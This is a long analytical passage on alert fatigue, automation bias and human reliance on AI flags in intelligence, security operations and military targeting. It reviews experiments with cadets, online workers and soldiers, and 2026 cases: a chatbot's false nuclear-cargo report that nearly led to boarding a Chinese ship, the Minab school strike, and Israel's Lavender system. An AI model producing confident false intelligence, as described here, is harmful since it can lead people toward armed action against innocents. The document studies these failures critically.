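The controllers' alerts were also fairly good. 53 percent were true, a rate at which people in a laboratory also responded promptly. A 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues, which Manzey and colleagues summarise, found that people responded quickly when at least 39 percent of alarms were true and clearly more slowly at 25 percent. The controller study is good evidence against the idea that any large share of false alarms causes distrust, but it is weak evidence about systems in which 1 flag in 100 is right.

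Other air traffic data show how hard it is to recognise fatigue from responses alone. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts examined, but many of the alerts were very brief. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimate that 62 percent of conflict alerts and 91 percent of low-altitude warnings at en-route facilities were nuisances. They based this estimate partly on how often controllers responded, so an alert that a fatigued controller wrongly ignored could count as a nuisance. The estimate therefore can't show whether controllers were right to ignore so many alerts.

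Even infrequent false alarms can be a problem. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* describes a West African system that issued 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, 313 of them false. That is about one alert a day, too few to overload controllers. But a controller who has seen only false alerts for months has good reason to assume that the next one is false too.

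### What intelligence analysts report

The experiments above are indirect evidence about people who analyse drone video and satellite images, and the accounts from inside the profession are testimony. In *Drowning In Data*, Martin, a former senior intelligence analyst, describes the shortage of analysts, the knowledge lost when contractors leave, and the time analysts lose reconciling systems that contradict each other. His observations about overload are informed, but he gives no figures for shift length, missed detections or burnout. His evidence that too much data harms decisions comes partly from a software company's survey of business leaders.

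Two stories about Project Maven are also suggestive. In one, five people missed a lot on a drone feed, but they were watching the video itself, so loss of vigilance or the rare-target effect is a likelier cause than false alarms. In the other, special operators disconnected an early version of Maven because they found it useless. This is a clearer example of distrust, but the account leaves out how many flags they had seen by then and how many were wrong.

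To measure alert fatigue, a unit would have to record which flags each analyst received, when in the shift they arrived, what the analyst did with them, and what each flagged item turned out to be. Units often cannot establish the last of these, for the same reasons that precision is hard to calculate. Burnout needs a separate measure, because an analyst may be exhausted by night work or by watching people die on screen rather than by false alarms.

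### Security operations centres

Researchers have studied the problem more closely in cybersecurity. A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that monitors an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Like intelligence analysts, SOC analysts triage flags for rare events, and some work for governments and defence companies.

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security operations centre (SOC) practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs, one of which was in the defence sector. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and 12 agreed that the number of alerts is overwhelming. The 99 percent in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. Another practitioner reported that 50 of every 200 alerts were legitimate.

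The interviews also showed that analysts use "false positive" for two things. In a false alarm, the software reports an event that did not happen. In what one interviewee called a benign trigger, it correctly reports an event that turns out to be harmless. For example, a tool detects an outdated and vulnerable version of Java that the company knows about and needs for an old system. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the 99 percent consisted mostly of benign triggers. They were responding in part to a puzzling result in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019), where interviewees did not consider false positives a major problem. The two studies are easier to reconcile if analysts regard most unwanted alerts as correct but unimportant.

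It isn't always clear whether an alarm counts as false. One interviewee had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alarm. The rule correctly found the words, but there was no attack or even a database command.

The same distinction applies to intelligence. A flag on a milk tanker is a false alarm, while a geofence alert for a man delivering bread is a benign trigger. A better image model would flag fewer milk tankers, but locating phones more accurately would not prevent the alerts for bread deliveries. To dismiss those alerts, the analyst needs to know who owns the phone and what he normally does.

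Secrecy can keep that kind of knowledge from analysts. One SOC engineer told Alahmadi and colleagues that some customers classify their network diagrams, so an analyst may never see them even though they are vital for judging an alarm. Analysts at centres that serve outside customers also pass on many doubtful alarms "to be on the safe side", as another engineer put it, because they fear appearing incompetent or incurring fines. This leaves the next person in the chain to deal with those alarms.

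In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts that the SOC of an American supercomputing centre recorded over four years. About 49 percent were benign triggers, and at least another 27 percent came from failed attacks. Only 0.01 percent were connected with successful attacks. At least three quarters of the alerts were therefore correct by the standards of the detection rules, even though almost none indicated a successful attack.

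The SOC had nine members and received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Even at the low end, nine people doing nothing but triage for eight hours would have had about 11 seconds per alert. Nobody can work at that pace, and the centre has handled some alerts automatically since 2020. We therefore can't tell from the volume alone how many alerts each person saw or how tired they were.

Analysts can leave some alerts unread and still discover an attack. One break-in at the centre in November 2021 set off about 1,100 alerts, so an analyst could ignore nearly all of them and still discover it. By contrast, a launcher that passes one camera may produce only one flag. A lack of alerts at the centre also did not rule out an attack, because 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period could not be detected from the alerts.

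A large volume of alerts can have a trivial cause. *Developing Visualisations to Enhance an Insider Threat Product* (Graham, Kukla and colleagues, 2021), a paper written partly by the product's vendor, examined nearly 900,000 alerts about the behaviour of one organisation's computer users. More than 100,000 of them came from a single pseudo-account that kept triggering the same alert. The analysts distrusted one source of alerts rather than alerts in general. The head of the team said that they valued alerts from rules they had helped to write above alerts from an AI component whose reasons they couldn't see.

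None of this shows how much worse an analyst gets after hours of false alarms. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) propose two useful measures: the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, and the fall in an analyst's accuracy since the start of the shift. As evidence that accuracy falls, however, they cite the perceptions that Alahmadi and colleagues collected and similar reports from practitioners. Few of the 87 core studies in their survey tested anything in a working SOC.

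The 2013 breach at Target, an American retailer, is equally hard to interpret. Attackers stole customers' credit card data. New software had detected their malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to staff in Minneapolis, who did not act on it. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the staff may have been sceptical of the alarm. That is plausible, but they could also have been overloaded or simply misjudged it.

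Ndichu and colleagues also describe how analysts cope with a constant stream of poor alerts. Some suppress whole categories, so nobody sees a real attack in one of them. Others read only the alerts that the tool rates as severe, or rely too heavily on its severity scores. They trust the tool to rank alerts even though they no longer take each one seriously.

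## When do analysts accept a wrong flag?

Someone who relies on a tool's severity ratings without looking at the alerts behind them shows automation bias. The idea goes back to the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who wrote in 1996 that people can use automated advice as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, people accept the advice and stop looking for evidence.

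### Commission and omission errors

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, and it comes from too much compliance. For example, the software labels a milk tanker as a launcher, and the analyst reports a launcher without studying the image. An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it, and it comes from too much reliance. For example, a launcher drives past in plain view on a live feed, and the operator does nothing because no alert appears.

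A miss by the software leads to an omission error only if someone had a chance to notice what it missed. If a launcher appears only in footage that nobody would have watched anyway, there is no omission error, because no analyst has relied on the software too much. Omission errors are harder to find afterwards because there is no flag to go back to.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two reasons why people follow wrong advice. They overlook signs of an error, or they consider the system's judgment better than their own. Sometimes it is better. Suppose the software labels 95 of 100 vehicles correctly, while a hurried analyst working alone would get 80 right. Always following the software would cut the analyst's errors from 20 to 5. Accepting those 5 wrong labels is automation bias only if the analyst relied on the software more than its accuracy warranted, for instance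 by not checking an image when a glance would have exposed the mistake.

An analyst who overrules the software more often to avoid those five errors may well make more than five new ones. Rejecting automated advice that is correct or better than one's own judgment is called algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. *Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering* (2023), from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, notes that people also work around or refuse a tool they distrust, however well it performs.

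The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers have to test people on both right and wrong output, because a person who always accepts or always rejects it will make no mistakes on one of the two.

### How one workplace can have both problems

The benefit of checking a flag depends on precision. Suppose each check takes two minutes. In the million-vehicle example, where 0.9 percent of flags are right, an analyst who would otherwise dismiss them all must check about 112 flags to find one launcher, which takes nearly four hours. If a different system's flags are right 99 percent of the time, an analyst who would otherwise accept them all must check about 100 to catch one mistake, which takes more than three hours. In both cases, nearly every check confirms what the analyst already assumed. If half of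 the flags were right, half of the checks would change the analyst's answer.

People therefore learn to dismiss flags from a system with low precision and accept flags from one with high precision. An analyst who receives flags from both systems in one shift could end up dismissing the first kind and confirming the second without opening either. In the chemical plant experiments by Manzey and colleagues, people with the most precise alarms also acted without checking more often. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. More accurate software can therefore make fewer errors in total but leave people less likely to catch each one.

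Under time pressure, analysts tend to choose whichever response takes less work. For most flags described so far, that is dismissal. But accepting is easier if the software has already drafted a report, because the analyst can accept it with one click. A rule can also make accepting easier, for example by requiring analysts to justify every dismissal in writing but not every acceptance.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of such extra work in a civilian task. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as wrong. The others also had to enter the correct figure, which made accepting the AI's figure the easier choice.

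The participants who had to enter corrections rejected fewer figures and let more wrong ones through. The effect was small, and they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy, at 68 percent, was no lower than the other group's 66 percent. In a flagging system, though, accepting a wrong flag and rejecting a correct one can do very different amounts of harm. A change that leaves overall accuracy the same may still be a bad one if it lets through more wrong flags on people's homes.

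Beck and colleagues also showed some participants three correct figures first and others three wrong ones. This made no meaningful difference to how they treated the next seven. The result seems to conflict with the cry-wolf effect, but three errors may be too few to cause distrust, and participants who overlooked them had no reason to lose trust. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants didn't help either, though it was only 75 pence.

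After the first three tables, participants spent an average of 48 seconds on each, less than the 72 seconds per decision in the Maven calculation. They caught 82 percent of slips in the AI's figures, such as a confused digit, and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31 percent of the errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. A person could find the first two kinds of error by comparing the figure with the table, but in the third kind the figure was in the table and the person had to work out what it meant. If analysts behave similarly, they will catch a mislabelled truck more often than a wrong inference about who is driving it.

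Participants with less favourable views of AI caught more of its errors, but they also rejected more of its correct figures. This is a correlation, and fewer than half of the participants had answered the questions about attitudes. Still, it suggests that two analysts with the same screen and training may accept different numbers of wrong flags.

Accepting one wrong flag can also cause distrust later. In *Trustable AI*, Dorton and Harper recount an incident on an American aircraft carrier training off Virginia. A junior sailor on watch reported a dangerous aerial threat, and the officer in charge of the ship's defence nearly called the crew to battle stations. The officer then realised that the threat could not be there, given the ship's location, the distance and other intelligence. The sailor did not know that the system was set to label every contact as the most dangerous thing it could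 not rule out.

The software had done what its designers intended. Its setting followed the same logic as a very low alert threshold. The sailor made a commission error by treating the worst case as the likely one. Afterwards, the officer lost trust in the sailor, the supervisor and their whole section, and the sailor became afraid to make firm calls. The section needed nearly half the deployment to regain the officer's trust. Dorton and Harper point out that the officer might have hesitated over a real threat during that time. An organisation can therefore move from accepting flags too readily to doubting them too much, and the doubt may fall on the people who pass them on.

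### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in an earlier survey. To match the cadets, they included only people aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

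Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They could tell from the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, which were partly hidden. In the five easier rounds, they could still see enough of every feature to work out the answer.

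After each identification, most participants received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. They described the adviser either as having undergone "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. In some rounds, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

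The main results cover the easier rounds with AI advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

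The second and third rows differ mainly because the researchers divided by different numbers of trials. The cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 trials, but the advice was wrong in only about half of those trials. Dividing 20 by half of 516 gives 7.8 percent, and the same calculation for the public gives 18.0 percent. The published figures of 8.3 and 18.2 percent come from a statistical model that is limited to 870 trials with wrong AI advice and adjusts for differences in age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI. These higher figures better measure how often people follow an AI when it is wrong. The cadets' rate is less than half of the public's by either measure.

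The figures in the last row, 44.4 and 45.1 percent, are poor evidence that either group was averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues call these cases algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. But the count probably includes people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. Otherwise, if the advice was right in about half of the 516 trials, the cadets rejected roughly nine out of ten pieces of correct advice, which is hard to believe. In the practice rounds the cadets were right about three times in four. If they did nearly as well in the easier rounds, most of the correct advice agreed with them. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

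The public scored 52 percent in the practice rounds, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing between two answers. A person who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so some of the apparent automation bias may have been a sensible response to not knowing the answer. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

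The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested, but whether it was a human or an AI made little difference. The public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' behaviour as a sign of good calibration, which is fair given what the cadets knew, but the "tested" adviser in this experiment was no more accurate than the other one. An analyst with the same habit would do well only if a vendor's claims about testing were true.

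There are other reasons for caution. The cadets were students with an average age of 22 who had seconds to look at a picture, whereas an analyst has experience, other sources and usually more time. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so three years of growing exposure to AI could account for part of the difference. Kahn and colleagues argue, correctly, that the task itself doesn't depend on technical knowledge, but willingness to trust an AI may depend on it. They suggest that West Point's training helped, but the academy also selects its students, and the study can't separate the effects of training and selection.

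The experiment did not test omission errors because participants without advice had no chance to revise their answers. The advice also came without an explanation, so the results apply to unexplained flags. Participants saw a verdict and a sentence about testing, but nothing about the wings or the tail.

### Knowledge of AI in nine countries

The public sample in the West Point study came from a larger survey, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). The survey gave the aircraft task to about 9,000 adults in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to be overconfident in it, and people who knew a lot to judge it more accurately. This pattern resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little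 knowledge overestimate how much they know.

One index combined quiz questions about AI, familiarity with AI and experience of using it. People at the lowest level of the index changed their answer after advice from an AI an estimated 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to a peak of 25 percent at levels in between and fell to 16 percent at the highest. For familiarity alone, the estimates followed a similar curve, rising from 19 percent to 29 percent and then falling to 22 percent.

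The curve measures how often people changed their answers, which is not the same as automation bias. It counts people who dropped a wrong answer because of correct advice, and so used the AI well, together with people who dropped a right answer because of wrong advice. People near the peak could be more gullible, more open to good advice, or both.

An additional analysis by Horowitz and Kahn comes closer to measuring appropriate reliance. It looks at people who did poorly in the practice rounds and gives the share of their changes that were improvements. That share was about half for those with the least background in AI and rose with AI background to nearly 70 percent. This supports the idea that people who know a lot about AI use it better. But there is no sign that people with a little knowledge use it worse than people with none, which is the more striking part of the theory.

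The upper end of the curve is also based on fewer people. Three quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. In the West Point study, which used a similar index, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, but the analysis tested only for a straight-line relationship and could have missed a curved one. The nine-country survey alone is therefore not enough to assume that a short course on AI will make analysts better or worse at rejecting wrong flags.

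People who were better at the task switched their answers less often after AI advice. Those who identified every practice aircraft correctly switched 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. Experienced analysts might therefore resist wrong flags better than novices, but their confidence could also lead them to resist correct ones.

People with above-average trust in AI were much more willing to follow an AI described as extensively tested than one described as untested, while those with below-average trust paid little attention to whether it had been tested extensively. A test certificate might therefore mainly reassure people who already trust the system.

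### A language model for military intelligence

Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, tested a task closer to an analyst's wider job than identifying aircraft, which is a detection task with a right answer on the screen. They recruited 30 German soldiers, mostly from a master's programme in intelligence and security, and analysed the results of 29. Of these, 14 had been randomly assigned an AI tool called deepCOM and 15 the same software with the AI functions turned off.

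The soldiers had 50 news articles. About a third were directly useful for learning about the chemical attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, a third mentioned the attack only in passing, and a third were about something else. The soldiers had 25 minutes to answer questions for a military commander, citing a source for each answer, and another five minutes to judge how likely various statements were. Some soldiers had AI functions that could answer a question directly, shorten articles and highlight names, places and dates. The others had an ordinary keyword search.

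Seven experienced military analysts supplied the standard for comparison. They did the same task without AI or a time limit and took 3 hours and 49 minutes on average.

The soldiers with AI scored 18.2 points, compared with 11.5 for those without it. Their probability estimates were also somewhat closer to the experts'. The clearest gains were on questions with short factual answers, such as who controlled the area at the time. On questions that called for longer arguments, the differences were too small to rule out chance. The soldiers with AI were no more confident in their judgments than the others, so the tool did not seem to make them overconfident.

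Two questions had no positive answer in the articles. One asked which other nations took part in the American air strike that followed the attack (none), and the other asked what indicated a conventional explosion without poison gas (nothing). The AI search got both wrong because, according to Nitzl and colleagues, it always found a passage that could seem to answer the question. Such an answer is much like a false alarm for an analyst, because the software presents something as relevant when there is nothing to find. Newer language models may do this less often.

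These two questions could have tested for automation bias, but Nitzl and colleagues don't report how many soldiers copied the wrong answers. The group with AI scored higher than the other group on both, as it did on all but one of the questions. Some soldiers may have opened the cited articles and noticed the mistake, or the soldiers without AI may have done worse for another reason, such as running out of time. Even if the number had been reported, 14 people and two questions allow at most 28 chances to see someone accept a wrong answer, which is too few for a precise estimate.

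The experiment is good evidence that the tool helped inexperienced analysts under time pressure, but it can't show whether they relied on it too much. An average score can rise even if people accept every error, provided the tool is right often enough. To find over-reliance, researchers would need to plant more wrong answers, record who opened the source, and compare how often each group got those questions wrong. They would also need to check for omission errors, because DeepCOM cut articles to between a third and half of their length, and a soldier who read only the short version could have missed whatever it left out.

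Three soldiers, however, had planned to use the highlighted names and places to find relevant articles but gave up after seeing mistakes such as people labelled as places. The group as a whole rated the automatic summaries highly, but a sentence missing from a summary is harder to notice than a mislabelled name. Users may therefore lose trust only in the functions whose errors they can see.

### How intelligence professionals gain and lose trust

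Dorton and Harper, two human-factors researchers at the company Sonalysts, interviewed people with experience in intelligence to learn how trust in AI develops in real work. They asked each person to choose an AI technology and describe an event that had made them gain or lose trust in it. Their early results on naval intelligence cover nine stories, four about gaining trust and five about losing it. The researchers noted which factors appeared in each story.

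Errors or false alarms appeared in three of the five stories about lost trust and in none about gained trust. Understandability, explainability or feedback, grouped as one factor, appeared in eight of the nine stories, including all five about lost trust. In one, a ship's captain could not tell whether it was safe to override a tool's navigation advice. In another, search and rescue planners could not find the errors in a mapping product's output because they did not understand the theory behind it. The captain's uncertainty could lead to following wrong advice or overriding correct advice, whereas the planners' lack of understanding would tend to make them accept wrong results.

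Understanding also helped people keep using an imperfect tool. Some analysts said they trusted a system because they knew why it made the mistakes it did. Usefulness appeared in three stories of each kind, and colleagues' recommendations appeared in two of the four stories about gaining trust. One analyst began to trust a tool before using it because the team already relied on it. That is a reasonable way to choose software, but a team could also pass on unjustified trust this way.

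Nine remembered events can't show how common any of this is. People tend to remember dramatic failures, and the interviews did not measure whether anyone's trust matched the tool's accuracy. A full version of the study, *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (Dorton and Harper, 2022), again found that explainability and performance were the most prominent factors in trust. Most incidents involved at least two factors, and trust often depended on other people, such as a system's developers or the people who used its results. Involving analysts in development also affected their trust.

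In these interviews, "explainability" is a broad term that includes general knowledge of how a system worked, which people could have learned from training, a manual or a conversation with a developer. The sailor on the aircraft carrier, for example, needed to know about one setting. The interviews did not compare this kind of knowledge with a note on each flag explaining why the system raised it.

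One of the stories comes close to appropriate reliance. A signals intelligence collector had learned that an AI system was good at flagging signals worth examining but bad at classifying them, so the collector used its alerts to decide where to look and did not depend on its classifications. The collector told Dorton and Harper that the system was satisfactory overall because it could point out things a person might have overlooked.

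## What do recent wartime errors show?

In the spring of 2026, an American analyst trusted a machine's judgment of what something was, the kind of output that the signals collector had learned to doubt. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. It is one of very few wartime errors whose path from software to armed response is publicly known in any detail.

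### The Chinese ship

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes a false report that reached American commanders about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An analyst in a special operations command had queried an AI chatbot using intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. AI also helped the analyst write this up in the usual format of an intelligence report.

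According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the analyst had the first chance to catch the error and missed it. Commanders then treated the report as accurate. Military aircraft took off and armed personnel prepared to board. Just before the planned operation, officials examined the report more closely, learned that AI had helped produce it, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called the operation off. CNN had four sources, but a passage of its story in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) attributes the boarding preparations and the airborne aircraft to two sources each.

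The mistake apparently came to light through the same intelligence the analyst had started from, so the military had the information all along. Anyone who compared the report with its sources could probably have seen the problem. But the familiar format gave readers little reason to check, because they normally assume a person has weighed the evidence behind a finished report.

This was a commission error, although it began with the analyst's question rather than a flag. The chatbot gave an alarming answer, much as the search tool in the German experiment returned passages for questions that had no positive answer. The base rate matters here too. If one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear components, and a chatbot wrongly reports them on one harmless ship in 1,000, asking about all 10,000 ships would produce about ten false reports for each true one. The analyst may have had a reason to suspect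 this ship, which would make the report more likely to be true, but no account includes that reason.

CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that its destination is also unknown. Outsiders therefore have only anonymous officials' word that the cargo was harmless. CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

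The most important unknown is why officials took a second look. If the military always examines the sources before boarding a foreign ship, a safeguard worked, though very late, but if one officer just happened to feel uneasy, the outcome was luck. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before, without saying how many, and that the armed forces have no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes.

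### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. The attack was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026).

Published death tolls for the Minab school strike range from about 150 to nearly 200. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives more than 150, and *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (PressTV, 2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, gives 168. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites reports of 150 to 175 dead, at least 123 of them children. Libnanews (2026) relays the highest figure,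 nearly 200 children and adults, from a CNN report of 7 July.

American records classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but that tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an investigation by the Los Angeles Times, reports that analysts reviewed the building several times in the following years but nobody updated the database. The main database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

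People had classified the building and failed to update its entry after it became a school, so the error was not a false positive of the SKYNET kind. None of these accounts shows that a model selected the school as a target.

Several groups could have caught the mistake. Albergotti's sources say that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps such targets on a list that military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers normally look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can request a software comparison of old and new satellite images. An optional step called target vetting checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone ordered it for Minab.

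Evidence against the database entry was public. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. A reviewer who saw only the old imagery would have had little reason to search further. The New York Times reported that this imagery was seven years old, which would make it about as old as the analyst's note.

CNN reported in July, citing three people familiar with the decisions, that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date, and approved strikes including the one on the school. This makes the failure look less like simple ignorance, but it is compatible with the story of the lost note. The note described changes at one site, whereas the warnings concerned the age of the information, so commanders could have seen the warnings without ever learning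 of those changes.

If CNN's sources are right, people dismissed a correct warning, which resembles alert fatigue more than automation bias. But fatigue may not have been the cause. American target data in Syria was sometimes 10 or 20 years old in the mid-2010s, and if most entries for Iran carried a similar warning, the warning would have done little to single out the school. Commanders may also have read the warnings carefully and accepted the risk. Nobody has published how many warnings there were or what commanders had to do to override them.

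### Old data or AI-driven tempo?

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, blame the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. They say the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, while Minab was a fixed site that planners had probably listed long before. Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than a human team. That holds only if the software has access to current images or public listings, since software that relied on the same database would have repeated the mistake.

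This account is weak evidence of what happened in this case. Much of it describes how the military usually selects targets, and it dates from 18 March, less than three weeks after the strike.

Other reporting focuses on speed. The Decoder says that Anthropic's Claude, a language model built into the Maven Smart System, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that US forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days and that human review of lethal decisions lacked funding. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the school strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The developer's experience is relevant to automated targeting, but it does not show that automation chose this target.

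The strongest evidence that AI played a role comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September, based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. According to Erfan's summary, investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed. Erfan's headline overstates this finding by presenting AI, one of four factors, as the cause the Pentagon blamed. The officials had seen more of the evidence than Albergotti's sources, but the public does not yet know what they meant by overreliance. It could mean that a model recommended the target, that people expected software to catch old entries, or that faster planning left reviewers less time.

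The two accounts are more compatible than their headlines suggest. Fast planning did not cause the error in the database, but it could have removed a chance to catch it. Slower planning might not have helped much, since reviewers had already missed the problem several times in peacetime. There may also have been enough time for review on the first day. Giving each of 1,000 targets an hour's review within 48 hours would take about 21 reviewers working at any moment, a small number for a military of that size. Finding trained people may have been harder. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once directed Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career and that he could barely fill such jobs in 2017. He also said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

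Some targeting experts want software to compare the target list with public services such as Google Maps and flag conflicts for human review. After the Los Angeles Times report, the Pentagon announced an initiative on AI agents, which The Decoder regards as a step in that direction. Such a check would raise many false alarms, but perhaps few enough to review. Suppose a list has 10,000 targets, 20 of which have become schools or clinics, and the software flags 90 percent of those and 2 percent of the rest. It would raise about 218 flags, of which only 18 would be correct, a precision of about 8 percent. At an hour per flag, 27 analysts could still review them all in about one working day. A false alarm wastes little time here, and the list is short compared with a day of traffic. The check would still fail if commanders could bypass its flags as easily as they reportedly bypassed the database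 warnings.

Secrecy has made all of this hard to settle. According to PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), officials involved in the investigation said the US knew within hours that its own forces were responsible. The Pentagon opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members, but it had not released the results when The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* appeared in July. Members of Congress called for publication that month, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In September, the public still knew the findings only through leaks.

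### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known allegation that people approved AI-generated targets almost automatically concerns Lavender, an Israeli military system. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. They said Lavender scored most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents on how likely they were to be militants, and that at one point it had marked 37,000 as suspects. Its signals included being in a chat group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses.

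According to the officers, the army checked several hundred randomly chosen names by hand early in the war and approved wide use of the system after finding that about 90 percent were correct. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that pace, one person could approve 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour days.

The reported 10 percent is a share of the people flagged, so it implies a precision of 90 percent, with 3,700 of the 37,000 people wrongly marked. That many errors would correspond to a false positive rate of only about 0.16 percent across Gaza's population, almost the same as the 0.18 percent in the SKYNET slides. Most of SKYNET's flags would still have been wrong because its couriers were much rarer. A system can therefore have far better precision than SKYNET and still wrongly flag thousands of people.

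Checking a target's sex could catch very few of these errors. The officers said Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. Many of them were men, so to find the mistake an officer would have had to look at the intelligence behind the score, find out who currently had the phone, or ask what work the man did. In some cases the facts would not have been enough, because the answer depended on which jobs in a Hamas-run government counted as military.

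The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. These rules do not disprove the testimony about what officers did under pressure, though that testimony came from six anonymous officers and cannot establish what every unit did.

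Later reporting conflicts with parts of both accounts. In December 2024 the Washington Post described Lavender as a machine-learning tool that gave each person a percentage score, which is hard to reconcile with the army's description of a database. The Post also reported that analysts had needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a prediction, and that the military cut this to one at the start of the war. This rule required more checking than the 20-second account suggests. But a soldier told the newspaper that an understaffed unit had sometimes attacked people with no such confirmation. Practice may have varied between units and months.

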